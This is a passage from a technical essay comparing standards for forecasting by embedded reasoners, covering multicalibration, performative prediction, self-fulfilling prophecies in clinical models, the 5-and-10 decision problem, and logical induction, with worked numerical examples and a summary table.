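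Many of the theorems assume that every case comes from one stable source. Online multicalibration works for any sequence of outcomes, but it guarantees only that the forecasts were right on average over the record so far. If the climate changes tomorrow, tomorrow's forecast may be badly wrong. A Bayesian whose hypotheses include the true one is better protected, but only because that hypothesis already describes how the climate will change.

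Averaging can also hide large errors about rare but important events. Suppose that on one day in 10,000 a dam has a 50% chance of failing, and the predictor gives a probability of 0. Weighted by how often such days occur, the error is 0.00005, which any ordinary tolerance allows. We can respond by requiring accuracy within the group of dangerous days, as the original definition of multicalibration does for groups in its class, or by weighting those days to reflect the damage a failure would cause.

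Neither change produces more data. Observing 100 dangerous days at one dam would take about a million days, or more than 2,700 years. The other standards don't remove this difficulty, because best-in-class risk is also an average and a logical inductor corrects its errors on rare sentences only eventually. For a one-time decision, the reasoner has to rely on groups of more common cases, such as small leaks at many dams, and no test on those cases can confirm that they are the relevant ones.

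Someone also has to choose the tests. Höltgen's theorem partly explains how, since the stakes in the umbrella example make weekends a group worth testing. Other standards need comparable choices, because a Bayesian has to choose a prior and an agnostic learner a hypothesis class. Logical induction avoids the choice but requires an impractical amount of computation. The choice is harder for an embedded reasoner than for a hospital, because the reasoner may have no outside auditor and would then have to find and run the tests with the same limited computing power it uses to make forecasts.

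### False models and hidden ignorance

Dwork and colleagues accept that a false model can pass every efficient test. Such a model may do little harm to a reasoner that only observes the world, if the tests cover the losses that matter to it.

A predictor that passes every test on past data may still fail once the reasoner intervenes in the world it predicts. Suppose a predictor forecasts rain from the position of a barometer's needle. It may pass every test on ordinary days, but if someone pushes the needle towards "fair", it will forecast dry weather whether or not rain is coming. No test on the recorded days can detect this mistake, because nobody touched the needle on those days.

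Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty*, makes a different objection, that one number doesn't show how much the forecaster doesn't know. She accepts that someone who decides only on the basis of a calibrated forecast can do no better than to treat it as the true probability. But one coin may be fair, while another has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances, and the right forecast for the next toss is 0.5 for both. Inspection would reveal the outcome only for the second coin, so a reasoner deciding whether to pay for an inspection needs more than the forecast.

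A Bayesian can represent the difference with a distribution over probabilities. The distribution for the fair coin puts all its weight on 0.5, while the one for the other coin puts half on 0 and half on 1. Hullman cites work by Viktor Bengs and colleagues showing that no loss function rewards honest distributions over probabilities in the way that a proper loss rewards honest probabilities. The data contain only outcomes, so the distributions can't be compared with true probabilities. Some proposed losses can even favour a predictor that appears certain of the probabilities when it isn't.

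A commenter on Hullman's post replies that we can sometimes estimate the missing probabilities, for example when several people independently label the same image. The commenter's own paper defines higher-order calibration for such situations. Repeated outcomes would help distinguish the two coins, because two tosses of the fair coin match half the time and two tosses of the other coin always match. This approach doesn't work for events that a reasoner sees only once, such as whether a particular patient survives.

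### Worlds that react to the forecast

An embedded reasoner's forecasts are part of the world and can change it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The construction team will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map the person draws will be accurate. A similar problem arises in rock-paper-scissors if each player can predict the other. Game theory solves this by having both players choose each move with probability 1/3, because then neither can gain by predicting the other.

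Reflective oracles extend this solution to agents that reason about one another's programs. A reflective oracle is a theoretical device that answers questions about what a program will do and randomizes its answer when a definite one would cause a contradiction. But agents in this framework need unlimited computing power, so the framework doesn't describe a reasoner smaller than its world.

A world that can query the reasoner resembles a distinguisher with oracle access, and a world that contains a copy of the reasoner resembles one with code access. For distinguishers with these kinds of access, the bounds on the size of a passing predictor grow exponentially or even doubly exponentially in 1/ε². This is only an analogy, because a distinguisher tests outcomes, while a world that reacts to forecasts also produces those outcomes.

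This difference matters because the audit-and-update proof needs p* to stay fixed while the predictor moves towards it. Suppose, as in the earlier rain example, that the outcome is 1 exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The algorithm starts with a forecast of 0.5, so the outcome is 0 and the correction lowers the forecast to 0. The outcome is then 1, so the next correction raises the forecast to 1. That makes the outcome 0 again, and the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

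The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate forecasts are generally impossible when forecasts affect outcomes, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate forecasts exist in this setting, but they didn't show how to find them efficiently. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an efficient method for finding forecasts that are multicalibrated on the outcomes they help to produce.

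The method runs an online multicalibration algorithm for n rounds. In each round it announces a forecast for a real case, observes the outcome, and saves the forecasting rule it used. For each new case, it picks one of the saved rules at random. The online guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, including outcomes that depend on the forecasts, so a random choice among the saved rules passes the tests on average, apart from sampling error. With 100 tests that vary continuously with the forecast, a million rounds keep every weighted error below about 0.022 with 99% probability.

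Unlike most earlier work on the problem, Perdomo's theorem allows outcomes to change abruptly with the forecast. For example, school counsellors may give extra attention to students whose predicted probability is below a cut-off, so a tiny change in the forecast can affect what happens to a student.

The theorem requires the outcome to depend only on the case and its announced forecast, in the same way during training and afterwards. It doesn't cover outcomes that depend on forecasts for other cases or on a copy of the program used to anticipate its forecasts. It also assumes that forecasts don't influence which cases arise. A forecast that drives some patients to another hospital, for example, violates this assumption by changing the population.

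### When accurate forecasts are not useful

Perdomo gives an example in which such forecasts are almost worthless. There are no features, and the chance of outcome 1 is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster can flip a coin between 0.5 and a number just above it. The first forecast is 0.01 too low and the second is 0.01 too high, so the errors nearly cancel on every test that varies continuously with the forecast.

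The expected squared loss of these forecasts is about 0.25. Always forecasting 0 would give a loss of only 0.01, because outcome 1 would then happen 1% of the time, and always forecasting 1 would give the same loss. The forecasts that pass the tests to any tolerance have nearly the highest loss of any strategy in this world.

A predictor is stable if no alternative has a noticeably lower loss on the outcomes that the predictor's own forecasts produce. Perdomo proves that, for squared loss, every predictor that passes suitable tests is stable. But this comparison ignores the fact that an alternative forecast would have produced different outcomes.

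With a looser tolerance of 0.01, the tests hardly restrict the forecasts in this example. Every constant forecast is off by exactly 0.01, so they all pass, whether they lead to outcome 1 almost never happening or almost always happening.

Forecasts with equally low loss can also differ in how useful they are. Suppose outcome 1 is the failure of a bank, and depositors withdraw their money if they expect it to fail. The bank fails 1% of the time if the forecast is 0 and 99% of the time if it is 1, yet both forecasts have a loss of 0.01. A reasoner that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank. Perdomo notes that the loss can also reward good outcomes, but the reasoner then chooses forecasts for their effects as well as their accuracy.

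### Actions not taken

The bank example assumes that we know what each forecast would cause, but a reasoner usually sees only what follows from its own choice. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer. It trains a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predictions. Patients with fast-growing tumours survive for less time on average, so they lose the treatment. But their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is treating the wrong patients.

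We can add numbers to the example. Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common and survival rates are as follows:

| Tumour | Six-month survival with radiotherapy | Six-month survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 60% for the others, and is perfectly calibrated. If the hospital now treats only patients with a prediction above 50%, survival among those with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%. The model even gets better at ranking patients, as the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 0.60 to about 0.71.

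A calibration check will show that something has changed, because the 40% prediction is now too high. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the model will predict 60% and 20% and be perfectly calibrated again. The hospital will keep withholding treatment from the patients whom treatment would help, and all later data will match the predictions.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related theorem for a single yes-or-no feature and a treatment that either everyone or nobody received before the hospital started using the model. If the model is calibrated both before and after that point, it changed treatment only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A useful model should therefore lose its calibration. For instance, if patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack receive a drug that prevents it, the original predictions will turn out too high.

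Stricter tests on the original records wouldn't have prevented the harm. Every patient in those records received radiotherapy, so the records would look the same whether 20% or 60% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly decides which caregivers can use the model and compares how their patients fare. They also recommend models that predict outcomes under each treatment. A trial that randomly assigned the treatment itself would provide outcomes for both options, so researchers could test a predictor on each.

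An agent that reasons about its own behaviour can also choose badly even when its forecasts about the option it takes are perfect. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability 0, and the usual formula for the expected result of taking the $10 divides by zero. The agent can then assign any value to the $10, and if it assigns $0, it never takes the $10 and never finds out that it was wrong.

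More reasoning can make this worse. Suppose the agent searches for proofs about what each option pays, and takes the $10 unless it proves that the $5 pays more. If it proved the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing", it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because an "if" claim counts as true in logic when its condition is false.

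So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent's logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

The criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues guards against such mistakes by requiring the agent to experiment. In this example, one hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and promises $10, which is more than the agent expects from the $5. So the agent must sometimes follow the recommendation, and since the promise holds every time, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often.

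Experiments can cause losses, however, and some can't be repeated. The criterion is based only on the reward in the current round, so it gives no reason to avoid an experiment that yields a high reward now but destroys the agent's future options.

### The four standards compared

Even a Bayesian whose hypotheses include the truth may never learn about untried actions, because a false hypothesis that differs from the truth only about those actions fits the observations equally well. The table compares the standards only as standards for prediction and does not address this problem.

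| Standard | Assumptions | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes with the truth included | The truth has prior probability π > 0, and the reasoner can compute what each hypothesis predicts | Total log loss at most ln(1/π) above that of the truth | A reasoner large enough to model its world; AIXI, which covers all computable worlds, is not computable |
| Best-in-class risk | A chosen hypothesis class, and usually one stable source of cases | Loss close to the lowest in the class, but not necessarily calibration | Data that grow with the complexity of the class, and a search that can be intractable |
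| OI | A chosen class of tests, and either one stable source of cases or outcomes that arrive in time to guide later forecasts | No test in the class has an advantage above ε | Moderate size if tests see at most one prediction, but potentially enormous if they can query or read the predictor; audits can be intractable |
| Logical induction | A process that gradually reveals which sentences are true, and traders limited to polynomial time | No trader makes unlimited gains with limited losses; related forecasts become coherent in the long run | A computable but impractically slow algorithm, with no general computable bound on how long learning takes |
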